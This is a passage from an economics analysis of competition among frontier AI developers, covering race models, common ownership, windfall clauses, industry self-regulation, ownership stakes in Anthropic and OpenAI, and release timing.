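| The firm deploys first | −10 | −50 |
| Its rival deploys first | −40 | −80 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, the payoff from deploying first is 30 higher than the payoff from coming second. The expected harm from the disaster is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it does affect whether deployment is worthwhile. For the first firm to break even, AGI would have to be worth 62.5 in the first column and 112.5 in the second. Firms will race for anything worth more than 12.5, so the range of values at which they race despite an expected loss grows as the disaster gets worse.

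The paper's comparison omits the bottom row and treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If a firm expects its rival to hold back for as long as the firm does, it is choosing between −10 and 0, and a worse disaster makes holding back more attractive. The two papers differ in what they assume about the rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also refuses to wait for a rival that never slows down, at least below the upper cut-off, but the rival may respond to restraint.

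Which assumption fits better may depend on how late in the race it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time, and a lead brings only higher profits. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, one deployment decides the outcome, so no firm can respond afterwards. Even there, a leader that could verify that its rival was years from deployment would have time to wait. But near the end, a firm that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

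*Racing to Ruin* gives another reason why danger might not deter firms. If the risk remains after development stops, a firm that stops avoids only additional risk. Suppose another year of development would raise profits by 7 percent but permanently add 2 percentage points to the annual risk. For a firm that discounts future profits at 10 percent a year and already faces a 10 percent annual risk, the added risk would cost about 0.02/(0.10 + 0.10), or 10 percent of its future profits. That exceeds the 7 percent gain, so the firm stops. A firm that already faces a 30 percent risk has less to lose. The added risk would cost it only about 0.02/(0.10 + 0.30), or 5 percent, so it continues.

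### Adding a third firm

Fudenberg and Koh's main model has only two firms, so we can only infer what it implies about a third. One firm racing is enough to raise the frontier, so if two of three firms pace and the third races, the two lose growth and face almost the same danger as if they had raced too. A smaller firm in the competitive fringe adds no risk until it reaches the threshold, but the leaders have to consider what it will do then.

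A third firm does not necessarily make pacing less attractive. If it hurts each rival's profits as much as the second firm did, racing together brings less growth, and the lower cut-off falls to (1 − *g*)(α − 2β). In the example this is zero, so three firms would prefer pacing together to racing together at any level of risk. The upper cut-off stays at 1.0, because a firm that slows down alone gives up as much as before. This widens the range in which either outcome is possible, so firms have to rely more on trusting each other to slow down. In the weakest-link experiments, pairs usually managed this kind of trust, but groups of three usually did not.

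The number of firms can also change how much each gains from pulling ahead. In another example from *Racing to Ruin*, firms divide a market according to their capabilities. A firm with a third of the market has more customers left to win than a firm with half, so it gains proportionately more by advancing. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a latest stopping point extends to more than two firms. The table extends the example to more firms, using one set of their numbers.

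| Number of firms | Latest time at which the race stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 89% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 92% |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models larger groups directly, but each firm chooses only once how much computing power to devote to making models more capable. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two firms, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. A common rule chosen to maximise the firms' joint payoff would reduce it to 6 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the figures are more informative than their levels. The chance generally rises with the number of firms because each firm bears a smaller share of the danger it adds and has more rivals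 to take the prize from. If only one firm adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way.

Firms must also watch every rival. Suppose a firm slows down and each rival takes a year on average to notice, independently of the others. The danger continues until the last rival notices, which takes an average of one year with one rival, 1.5 with two, 2.1 with four and 2.8 with nine. An evaluator that informed every firm at the same time could keep the wait at one year, however many firms there were.

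## Firms with linked interests: shared ownership, alliances and partial coalitions

A firm that owns a fifth of its rival gets back a fifth of any profit that the rival takes from it, so it has less reason to compete hard. Links like this can matter as much as the number of firms. The *coupling weight*, *w*, is how much a firm values a rival's profit relative to its own. It is 0 for independent firms and 1 for firms that act as one. *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017) notes that Francis Edgeworth called it a coefficient of "effective sympathy" in 1881.

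In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each firm gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful firm gets 0. Now suppose a firm adds *w* times its rival's payoff to its own. If the rival is careful, being careful is worth 3 + 3*w* and rushing is worth 4. If the rival rushes, being careful is worth 4*w* and rushing is worth 1 + *w*. Being careful is better in both cases once *w* exceeds one third, so two firms with weights above that level would both be careful even if they did not trust each other or expect to meet again.

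### An effective number of firms

When an independent firm expands in Cournot competition, it counts the fall in price only on its own sales. A linked firm also counts *w* times the loss on its rivals' sales, so it stops expanding sooner. If *n* equal firms each make *q* units, the margin settles at *q* + *w*(*n* − 1)*q* instead of *q*, and the price is the same as in a market with

*n*/(1 + *w*(*n* − 1))

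independent firms. Five firms with *w* = 0.5 act like 1.67. As *n* grows, this effective number approaches 1/*w*, so even a very large number of firms with *w* = 0.25 act like four.

The next table applies this to the earlier Cournot example, where firms have a unit cost of 10. The last column uses the earlier example in which each unit of safety work saves the whole industry 12. An independent firm does 12/*n* units, and a linked firm does 12 divided by the effective number.

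| Market | Effective number | Price | Profit per firm | Safety work per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent firms | 100 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 100 firms with *w* = 0.25 | 3.9 | 28.4 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 4 independent firms | 4 | 28 | 324 | 3 |
| 5 independent firms | 5 | 25 | 225 | 2.4 |
| 5 firms with *w* = 0.5 | 1.7 | 43.8 | 380 | 7.2 |

The first row is close to perfect competition. Linking those hundred firms gives them about the same margin as four independent firms. Each linked firm also does about as much safety work as each of those four, so total safety work rises from 12 units to 309. But each linked firm still earns only 13, so it could pay for a cheap check on every sale but not for a round of testing that costs 50. Any of the four independent firms could easily afford that testing.

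The same effective number applies to agreements that depend on repeated dealings. In the price-cutting example, *n* independent firms need a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*n* to sustain the agreement. For linked firms, the effective number replaces *n*, because a firm that cheats now gives some weight to the profits it takes from the others. For five firms with *w* = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.40.

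That result is also the main objection to links, because it is an agreement to overcharge. Buyers pay 43.8 in the last row of the table, compared with 25 in the row above. López and Vives cite a theoretical paper showing that minority stakes can help firms collude, and a later study that found evidence of this.

Links can also put a firm at a disadvantage when it is the only careful one, because owners who share in a cheaper rival's profit would rather let that rival make the sale. Suppose one of the five linked firms takes on an extra safety cost per unit. If it cares only about its own and its rivals' profits, it stops selling when that cost reaches 6.9, even though it could survive much higher costs. One of five independent firms would stop at 18.

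A newcomer without links undoes much of the effect. If the hundred linked firms give no weight to the newcomer's profit, its entry raises the effective number of firms from 3.9 to 4.9, and it sells about 26 times as much as each linked firm.

### Shareholders in common

The most widespread link is a shareholder who owns part of several competitors. Suppose a fund holds 20 percent of two rival firms, and the founder of the first holds 40 percent of it and none of the second. Thousands of small investors own the rest. If managers weigh each shareholder's interests by that shareholder's votes, the first firm's weight on the second is

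(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.2

The numerator is the fund's votes in the first firm multiplied by its stake in the second. The denominator multiplies each shareholder's votes in the first firm by its stake in that same firm, then adds the results for the fund and the founder. Without the founder, *w* would be close to 1, because the fund would be the only shareholder large enough to matter. If the fund's shares had no votes, *w* would be 0. Knowing who owns the shares is therefore little help in estimating *w* without a theory of who controls the firm.

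In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017) tested whether common ownership raises American air fares. Airlines suit this test because each route is a separate market, and the same airline faces commonly owned rivals on some routes but not on others. By their estimate, fares on the average route were about 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been under separate ownership. In 2009 the asset manager BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors, which increased the common ownership of some airlines for reasons that had little to do with airlines. Estimates based on that purchase alone suggest that common ownership raised fares by 10 to 12 percent.

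Shared ownership can raise airfares without any investor asking an airline for higher fares. Azar and colleagues suggest that large diversified investors fail to demand tougher competition, which leaves managers free to enjoy the "quiet life" that Hicks described.

The finding is disputed. The airline study's measure of common ownership combines shareholdings with airlines' shares of each route, and Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tested the two parts separately. The link with fares remained when they replaced the true ownership data with made-up data, but disappeared when they replaced the market shares instead. The link also weakened when they changed the assumptions about who controls a bankrupt airline, and at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied. Azar and colleagues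 replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the made-up data were faulty, because a version meant to hold market shares fixed was strongly correlated with them.

Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, measured the weights directly and added a second kind. An index fund owns companies in nearly every industry, and those companies gain when airlines fly more people for less. In their model, a firm's margin is proportional to

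*s* + (1 − *s*)*w* − *v*

where *s* is its market share, *w* is its weight on rivals and *v* is its average weight on firms in other industries. For a firm with a quarter of its market and no links, this is 0.25. Raising only *w* to 0.2 gives 0.40, but raising both weights to 0.2 gives 0.20, which means lower prices than with no links at all. The airline data fitted this pattern. Fares rose with common ownership inside the industry and fell with common ownership across industries, and the three largest index fund managers were associated with lower fares overall.

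An investor with shares in every industry has one reason to care about safety that a shareholder in AI alone lacks. It also owns the banks and hospital companies that a misused model might damage, so it bears some of the harm that a developer would otherwise ignore. Azar and Vives mention evidence that common owners persuaded oil companies to adopt targets for cutting carbon emissions. But such an investor also gains if cheap AI raises profits in other industries, so it may want developers to move faster. It also has no financial reason to care about harm to people if that harm doesn't reduce company profits.

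### Joint research

Linked firms have more reason to do research that their rivals can use. Suppose a project costs a firm 20, saves it 10 and saves each of four rivals 8. An independent firm would not do the project. A linked firm with *w* = 0.5 would, because it values the project at 10 + 0.5 × 32 = 26. If each rival saved only 1, the project would be worth 12 to the linked firm, which would not do it either.

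López and Vives study how links between firms affect research that cuts production costs. When most of the benefit spreads to rivals, stronger links raise both research and output. When little of it spreads, stronger links lower both, because the research would mainly take customers from rivals whose profits the firm now values. In between, research rises but output falls, so buyers pay more. The weight that firms should put on rivals' profits, judged by the benefit to society as a whole, rises with the number of firms. It is lower, and often zero, if only buyers' interests count.

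A published safety method is close to the first case, so links should encourage such research more than they encourage secret work on capabilities. However, discoveries that make models more capable can also spread quickly between companies, and links would encourage that research too.

Firms can get some of the same benefit without owning stakes in each other, for example by funding a joint laboratory to develop safety methods. Shared ownership may make such projects easier to arrange. López and Vives cite a study of American companies by He and Huang (2017), which found that common ownership was associated with more joint ventures and more patents per dollar of research spending.

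### Sharing the prize

Firms could also agree to share what they win. If two firms pool half of their profits and divide the pool equally, each keeps 75 cents of every dollar it earns and gets 25 cents of every dollar its rival earns. That makes *w* one third, just enough to change the prisoner's dilemma above. With three firms, the same arrangement makes *w* one quarter. Pooling ordinary profits would also stop the firms from competing on price, so it would be an obvious target for antitrust law.

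The *Windfall Clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids part of this problem. AI developers would promise to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes instead of to rivals. A firm that expects to give away most of those profits has less reason to take risks to earn them.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause, a pledge to give some or all of the prize to good causes, to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. In that model, enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success. The paper adds a *donation enmity*, which is 0 if a firm is as happy for the prize to go to good causes as to keep it, and 1 if it considers donating the prize as bad as a disaster. For two firms with an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of 2 and a donation enmity of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 23 percent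 without a clause, 14 percent if they pledge half of the prize and zero if they pledge all of it. Both firms expect to be better off with the full pledge than with no clause.

The next table, calculated from their formulas, shows how much firms can dislike giving away the prize and still gain from pledging all of it.

| Number of firms | Risk of disaster without a clause | Highest donation enmity at which signing pays |
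|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 32% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.81 |

When more firms compete, each has more to gain from the clause, because the race is more dangerous, and less to lose, because it would probably not have won anyway. But in Bova and colleagues' version, the clause takes effect only if all competitors join, so any one of them can block it. A company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world might also be able to ignore courts that tried to enforce the clause. The result of zero risk depends on the model's assumption that firms cut corners only to win.

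In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a more drastic promise: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

Armstrong and colleagues' model shows why a merge-and-assist promise could help. When capabilities are public and enmity is 1, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the next team, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.3 and 0.7. The leader is only 0.2 ahead, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If the second team joins the leader, the nearest rival is 0.8 behind and the risk falls to 20 percent. But if the third team's capability is 1.25, the merger lowers the risk only to 75 percent. The promise therefore does little to reduce the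 risk when other competitors are close behind. The company that made the promise must also judge whether its rival deserves help, when its staff and investors have most to lose by saying yes.

### When firms share a reputation

Firms with no shared ownership can still all suffer if the public blames them for one firm's accident. Two American industries tried to make use of this shared risk, with very different results.

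After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the electricity companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his book about it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which describes the companies' position well, because another bad accident anywhere might have closed all their plants. INPO's teams, which included staff from other companies, inspected and graded each plant. The grades were confidential, but chief executives saw one another's at an annual meeting, and the industry's own insurer took them into account. Dozens of companies took part, far more than the number at which cooperation usually failed in laboratory experiments.

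It helped INPO that most of its members were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a rival. INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had the power to close plants. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Its criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the NRC shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. Plants became more reliable during the 1980s, but the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

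In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to follow the codes. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the pollution of members with that of other chemical companies and found that members improved more slowly. The programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties at the time, so a company could enjoy a better reputation without following the codes.

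Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants. Perhaps members feared accidents most, because explosions are more likely to make the news than routine emissions. AI developers who act mainly to protect a shared reputation might likewise prevent visible failures but neglect harms that nobody can trace to a model.

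### When only some firms join

An alliance can benefit its members without including every firm. Suppose a safety measure costs a firm 1 and gives every firm in the market, including the one that pays, a benefit of 0.4. No firm will pay for the measure alone. If *k* firms agree to adopt it, each member gets 0.4*k* − 1. Each member would lose 0.2 in an alliance of two and gain 0.2 in an alliance of three, so the alliance needs at least three firms.

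A group of three is also the largest that stays together. In a group of four, each member gets 0.6, but a member that leaves gets 1.2 without contributing anything, because the other three still gain by continuing. If a member left a group of three, the remaining two would give up and the benefit would disappear.

With three firms in the market, all of them join. With ten, three join and gain 0.2 each, while the other seven gain 1.2 each without contributing. The total gain is 9, compared with 30 if all ten took part. Each member would gain more if another firm had joined in its place, so each firm may hold back in the hope that others will form the group.

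Now suppose the benefit to each firm is only 0.12. A group then needs nine members before it gains anything, and nine of the ten firms can form a stable group. But even if all ten joined, each would gain only 0.2. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found the same pattern for treaties that countries will keep to without an outside enforcer. These treaties can attract many members mainly when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve separately, and most countries stay out when it would achieve a lot.

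Coupling weights make this problem easier to solve, particularly in large groups. In a simple example, a firm can pay a cost of 1 to give every firm, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. If there are ten firms and it puts a weight of *w* on each rival's gain, it values the total benefit at 0.4 × (1 + 9*w*). It will pay without any agreement once *w* reaches about 0.17. With three firms, *w* would have to reach 0.75, because fewer rivals share the benefit.

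Members of an alliance may also lose customers to firms outside it. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed that this can make even a full merger of the members unprofitable. In the earlier Cournot example, each firm earns 506 in a market of three and 900 in a market of two. If two of the three merge, the merged firm earns 900, less than the 1,012 the two earned in total before. It cuts output to raise the price, and the outsider replaces part of that output. In this model, a merger that saves no costs lowers the merging firms' combined profit unless it includes at least 80 percent of the firms in the market. With five firms, a merger of four only breaks even, and with ten, at least nine have to merge to increase their profit.

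Salant and colleagues' result depends on firms selling identical products and competing on quantity. In *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition* (1985), Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson showed that when firms sell different products and compete on price, mergers of any size can be profitable, because outsiders respond to the merged firm's higher prices by raising their own. AI models differ, but an alliance to slow down might still resemble the mergers that Salant and colleagues studied if outsiders buy the chips its members no longer want.

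At least one developer, Anthropic, seems unwilling to belong to a small group. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic sees every part of pacing except the outside evaluators as something the whole industry has to do.

Alliances may also turn a loose race into a contest between two blocs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2 face a 39 percent risk of disaster. If they form two blocs and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 23 percent. But if each bloc comes to see the other's victory as equal to a disaster, the risk rises to 42 percent. Blocs that follow national borders seem especially likely to become this hostile. In Polborn's model, where two competitors are more dangerous than five, forming two blocs could raise the risk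 even without added hostility.

### Who owns whom in AI

The largest AI developers have close financial ties to cloud companies that sell competing models. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies held shares in the developers or rights to part of their revenue. Some had consultation or exclusivity rights, and the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

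At the time, Amazon had publicly invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google about $2.6 billion. By November 2026, when Anthropic went public, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Amazon also held notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all, though its contract limits when it can convert them.

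Ownership of OpenAI is harder to establish. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's at 26 percent, though newer investors may have reduced both. OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it was raising $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the chip maker Nvidia, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If those sums all bought shares at that price, Amazon got about 6 percent and Nvidia about 3.6 percent. Amazon therefore has a stake in both leading AI start-ups.

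A firm's stake in another company sets the weight it places on that company's gains. Google receives 13.4 percent of whatever Anthropic's shareholders gain, so its weight on Anthropic is about 0.13. Amazon's is about 0.15, and Microsoft's weight on OpenAI is at most about 0.27. All three are below the one third needed in the prisoner's dilemma. In a Cournot market made up of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with no other links between them, Google's stake would make the three act like 2.87 independent firms.

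These weights also run in only one direction. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no votes, and Anthropic's seven founders keep control through a special share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the founders' company holds 50.1 percent of the votes. If Amazon ran Anthropic for its own benefit, it would want Anthropic to value each dollar of OpenAI's profit at about 0.41 (0.06/0.146) of a dollar of its own. Because Amazon has no votes, the weight Anthropic puts on OpenAI's profit could be close to zero. At OpenAI, the foundation, not Microsoft, appoints the board.

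Common ownership by ordinary investors is likely to grow as more developers sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutional investors will, in effect, own shares in all the large AI companies. If this led each of three developers to give each rival's interests 0.1 times the weight of its own, they would act like 2.5 independent firms. Founder control makes even 0.1 look too high for now, at least at Anthropic.

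Investors without votes can still influence a company through money and supplies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Such a condition encourages Anthropic to sell more, whereas a link between rivals in the Cournot model would encourage them to sell less. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the services, so it would still owe the money if it slowed down.

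Chip makers have even less reason to favour restraint. A group of suppliers including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Nvidia alone agreed to buy $10 billion. A chip maker that owns part of several developers may not care which of them wins, but it earns more if all of them keep buying chips. This resembles Azar and Vives' finding that airline fares were lower where owners also had interests in other industries, which presumably meant more flights.

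The effect of links between firms depends on whether they connect rivals or connect developers to their suppliers. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that slowing AI down would be easiest if rivals merged or cooperated but separate companies made the chips, collected the data and trained the models. Any one of those companies could then slow development. If each of five companies had an independent 20 percent chance of being cautious enough to do so, the chance that at least one would is 67 percent. A supplier that invests in a developer has less reason to slow it down, because refusing to supply it would reduce the value of the supplier's shares in that developer.

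Supply ties might make it easier to detect when a developer breaks a promise to slow down. The FTC found that cloud partners can get data on developers' finances, model performance and computing needs, so a cloud company could notice a broken promise long before the public did. Delays in noticing are among the main obstacles to such promises. But Google and Amazon can monitor Anthropic this way and not the reverse, and Anthropic warned in its filing that cloud companies might use what they learn to improve their own competing products.

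## The frontier AI developers: how many there are and how they respond to one another

Late in 2026, three companies sell the strongest AI models available to the public and take most of the revenue: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that, at the end of 2025, Anthropic had 40 percent of a $37 billion market for business customers, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those shares put the Herfindahl index between 2,770 and 2,914, depending on how many firms divide the other 12 percent, so the effective number of firms is about 3.5.

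*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can switch between AI models by changing one line of code. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration there averaged 3,500 in the spring of 2026, equivalent to a market split equally among 2.9 developers. OpenRouter excludes large corporate contracts and the developers' own products, such as ChatGPT, so its data mostly represent customers who can easily switch.

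Other definitions give higher numbers. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also train large models, which makes five American developers. Six American companies signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, but the sixth, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are some months behind, and many of them let anyone download their models' weights. Brookings does not count them as significant players in the business market. But it quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, who says there is an 80 percent chance that a start-up seeking the firm's money uses a Chinese open model.

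In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the gap between the best model and the best one with downloadable weights fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations between early 2024 and spring 2026, on a scale that combines many benchmarks. The best model improved by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so by this estimate the gap shrank from roughly nine months to four and a half. The comparison covers only released models. The leading developers use stronger models internally before releasing them, so their real lead is probably longer.

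High costs help keep the number of leaders small. Brookings reports that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend $610 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026, about three times as much as two years earlier. Even Apple chose to use Google's models instead of building its own at that scale.

For most of this period, the leaders had little profit to spend on safety. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that OpenAI had about $3.5 billion left in 2025 after paying to run its models, and spent $8.3 billion on computing for research. Anthropic had about $1.5 billion left and spent $4.1 billion. Investors covered the difference, as in Amodei's example of a company that loses money although each of its models makes some. By September 2026, however, Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace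 the Frontier?*

### What the fringe could undo

If the three leaders agreed to stop improving their models for a while, they would still lose customers to other developers. Zhang and colleagues' estimates let us compare that loss with what one leader would lose by stopping alone. The market is treated as three equal leaders with 27 percent of use each, and other models with the remaining 19 percent. Buyers are very sensitive to capability, so three months of normal progress roughly doubles a product's chance of being chosen relative to one that has not improved.

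If one leader with 27 percent of the market pauses for three months, the other 73 percent roughly doubles in weight, to about 148. The leader's share of customers' use then falls to 27/(27 + 148), or 15 percent, a drop of 43 percent. If all three leaders pause, only the remaining 19 percent of the market doubles, and each leader's share drops by 16 percent. The next table extends this calculation.

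| Length of pause | Loss if one leader pauses | Loss to each if two pause | Loss to each if all three pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 months | 43% | 32% | 16% |
| 6 months | 69% | 59% | 37% |

By this estimate, the three leading developers could pause together for three months at about the cost of pausing alone for one month. An agreement between only two of them would help much less, because the third would take many of their customers.

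The figures are rough. Buyers take about five and a half weeks to make half of any adjustment, so a developer would lose less from a short pause than the table shows. Companies with long contracts move even more slowly. The 19 percent also includes free services and small models that Zhang and colleagues could not identify, so it is a poor measure of the Chinese open models alone.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the competitive fringe would keep improving at the same speed if the leaders paused together. In the six-month row, the best open model would overtake the paused leaders after about four and a half months. Brookings cites the analyst Mary Meeker's view that any competitor with enough money can quickly copy the leaders' innovations. If the fringe advances mainly by copying, it would slow down soon after the leaders paused, and they would lose less of their lead.

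The leaders could also agree to withhold one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, while improving everything else. A fringe developer might then release a model with that ability four or five months after the leaders could have done so, and nobody could recall its weights. The delay would still be useful if it gave defenders time to repair their software. But a longer delay would need the agreement of every developer that could soon build such a model, including those in China, so for this purpose *n* is well above three.

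Leading AI developers already refuse to deal with particular rivals. Brookings reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used them to test GPT-5 before launch, and blocked xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, in January 2026. This resembles Roux and Thöni's experiment, in which punishing individual firms helped large groups cooperate. But Anthropic cut off its rivals to protect its business, and a developer that lost access for skipping safety tests could switch to another leading developer's model or an open one.

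### Founders who distrusted the existing developers

Worries about safety helped create all three leading developers, as Scott Alexander described in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, with Demis Hassabis and others. Alexander guessed that they hoped to bring the best researchers together under careful leaders, so that nobody would have to race. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others then founded OpenAI as a non-profit, which Alexander thought probably started a race with DeepMind. Later, some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more careful. Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023.

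On one reading of this history, each attempt to make the race safer added a competitor. A founder who is more careful than the average developer may raise the overall level of caution and still shorten everyone's lead. A form of the unilateralist's curse also applies, because one group that overrates its own caution is enough to add a competitor. People who left a company because they distrusted its leaders may also find it hard to rely on those leaders' promises later, as a joint slowdown would require.

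Amodei takes the opposite view. He describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can be careful and still succeed commercially, so others have to compete on safety too. This could happen if staff, customers or governments hold each company to the best standard in the industry, whereas a monopolist would have no competitors to be compared with.

Alexander had another reason to want careful people in the lead. He wrote that if safety campaigners shamed AI companies into slowing down, they would mostly affect the companies capable of feeling shame, and the lead would pass to the ones just behind, such as Facebook. Using made-up dates, he asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. Four extra years might not make up for a less careful winner, but he thought thirty might.

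### How closely one release follows another

Developers have strong commercial reasons to watch each other's releases. Zhang and colleagues found that a typical leading model lost half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of the end of its first month on sale, and 96 percent within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts explained almost none of the loss.

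They then modelled the timing of releases as a *preemption game*, in which each player gains by moving before the other. If a developer with 27 percent of the market pulls ahead of equal rivals by 0.3 standard deviations, or about three and a half months of progress, its share rises to 46 percent. If it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14 percent. Because the gain is larger than the loss, a firm would rather jump ahead and then fall back for a time than stay level with its rivals.

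In the model, two equal firms each decide every month whether to release an updated model or wait. When a release costs between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the market's annual revenue, each firm releases four to six times a year, usually one or two months after its rival and never in the same month. Competition adds one or two releases a year per firm, since each would release only three or four times a year if the two chose their dates to maximise their joint profit. The result is fragile because the model has no equilibrium of this simple kind when a release costs between 1 and 3 percent of revenue.

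Zhang and colleagues also found that firms and buyers together would do best if firms released models more often than they do under competition. Their calculation shows that buyers benefit from frequent new models, but it leaves out the risk of disaster and doesn't show whether anyone has time to test the models properly.

The marketplace data suggest even closer timing than the model predicts. Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks and released 8 of the 30 leading models in the sample. Its releases came a median of one week after a rival's. Rivals released 22 models, so some short gaps would have occurred by chance, but if those releases had fallen at random over the 116 weeks, the median gap would have been between three and four weeks. The observed gap is clearly shorter, though it is based on only eight releases.

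A short gap between launches also does not show who was reacting to whom. Anthropic may have hurried to answer a rival, or the rival may have hurried to get in first. Both may also have been waiting for the same new chips. No company can train a leading model in a week, so one that reacts that fast must be changing the launch date of a model that was nearly ready. The last round of safety testing happens at the same stage, so it seems to be the work a company is most likely to cut when it hurries a launch. OpenRouter's data do not cover testing, so they cannot show whether this happens. The game has only two players, so it cannot show what a third would change.

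### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies allow them to change their safeguards in response to what rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that if another company was already creating a serious danger, its own models would add little risk, so it might lower its safeguards.

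The replacement argument holds that one developer's restraint achieves little because a less careful rival will take its place. Its strength depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to the least careful developer, so one lax company may undo most of what the others achieve by refusing. The argument is weaker if each company's models might independently escape human control, because a second careless company then roughly doubles the risk.

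More rivals also make it more likely that such a clause will take effect. If each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two rivals and 41 percent with five. The companies may also have wanted these clauses simply to keep their options open, as firms in most industries like to do.

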